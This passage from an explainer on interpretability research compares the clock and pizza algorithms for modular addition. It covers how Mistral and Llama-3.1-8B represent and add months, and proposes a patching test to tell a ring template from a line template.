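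Zhong and colleagues reported that networks switched sharply between the algorithms as their width and the strength of their attention changed. Some networks contained several imperfect copies of the pizza algorithm. A later paper, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), disputes that these are two different algorithms. It describes both kinds of network as using an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders after division by several different numbers. In one pizza network with 59 positions, a group of neurons responded to numbers about four apart. Several such groups with different spacings can together identify a single answer.

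Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues raise a more specific objection. They found discs in first layers, even in the "clock" network that Zhong and colleagues had published. Activity in both that network and the published "pizza" network was also strongest when the two input numbers were close together, which Zhong and colleagues had treated as a mark of the pizza. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues prove that, under conditions they confirmed in trained networks, a disc or a torus must appear if each first-layer neuron receives a wave in a plus a wave in b. They accept that the clock is possible in theory but argue that it doesn't arise in practice.

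The disc is strong evidence that these networks don't use the clock algorithm. If a network has only the midpoint of two opposite numbers, no later layer can recover their sum at that frequency. This is evidence about which algorithm these networks use, more than about whether two algorithms are possible. The two formulas still make different predictions from the same input circle.

### Months on a circle, sums in base 10

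A language model's computation can be very different from what the shape of its representations suggests. Engels and colleagues found a circle at the final token as well as at the starting day. At layer 25 of Mistral, they subtracted everything the starting day and the duration could explain separately, and the remainder formed a clear circle in the order of the answers. They suggested the model might use something like the clock or pizza algorithm.

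Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, reached a different conclusion for Llama-3.1-8B. That model also represents the months on a circle, but it adds them as ordinary numbers. To find the month six months after August, it calculates 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. The features it uses for the sum repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers, as expected for base-10 arithmetic, rather than every 12. The model uses the same features for other addition tasks.

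This doesn't contradict the patching results. The model could read August from the circle, convert it to 8 and then add. Writing October into the circle would change the 8 to a 10 and the final answer to April, just as it would if the model added angles. Feucht and colleagues also studied a different model from those in the patching experiments, so Mistral may still use a circular method.

Of Mistral's 19 wrong answers about months, 17 were one month too early, including four where it answered December instead of January. Either a slightly wrong angle or an ordinary sum that was one too low, such as 12 instead of 13, would produce these errors, so they don't show which method Mistral uses. Comparing questions with the same answer but different sums would be more informative. "Six months after August" and "one month after January" both lead to February, but the sums are 14 and 2. A clock algorithm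 gives these sums the same position on the circle of twelve, while ordinary addition has to represent them differently until the model converts them to a month.

### An intervention that separates two templates

A researcher can test which of two templates describes the arrangement a model uses by leaving an item out of the fit, then replacing its representation with each template's prediction in turn. Kantamneni and Tegmark ran a similar test, replacing a number's representation with points from a helix and from competing shapes.

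Suppose a researcher is comparing two templates for the months, a ring and a straight line, and leaves out January. For each template, the researcher fits a linear map from the template's coordinates to the centroids of the other eleven months, then uses it to predict January's centroid. Each prediction is a weighted sum of the other centroids. With the ring, December and February each get a weight of 0.30, because January lies between them. With the line, February gets a weight of 0.36 and December gets −0.18, because January and December are at opposite ends.

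The next step is to run the prompt "Four months from August is" and replace August's representation with each predicted point, in a layer before the model copies the month elsewhere. The table shows where the predictions would fall if the months were truly arranged in each of three ways, and the answer a model would give if it read each point as the nearest month.

| True arrangement | Ring's prediction for January | Line's prediction for January |
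|---|---|---|
| Evenly spaced ring | January, so the answer is May | Beyond April, so the answer is August |
| Evenly spaced line | July, so the answer is November | January, so the answer is May |
| Twelve equidistant clusters | Equally close to December and February, so April or June | Closest to February, so June |

Only the correct template makes the model answer May. If neither template does, the months may be separate clusters or have a shape not on the list. An open arch would also fail the ring's test. If the squared distance between months equals the number of steps between them, the point predicted by the ring template is farther from January than from any other month.

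As a control, the researcher should run the same procedure with the real centroid of January. If that doesn't produce May either, the researcher has chosen the wrong layer or token, and the templates' failure means nothing. Repeating the test with each month left out in turn would show whether one template works for every month or only for some.
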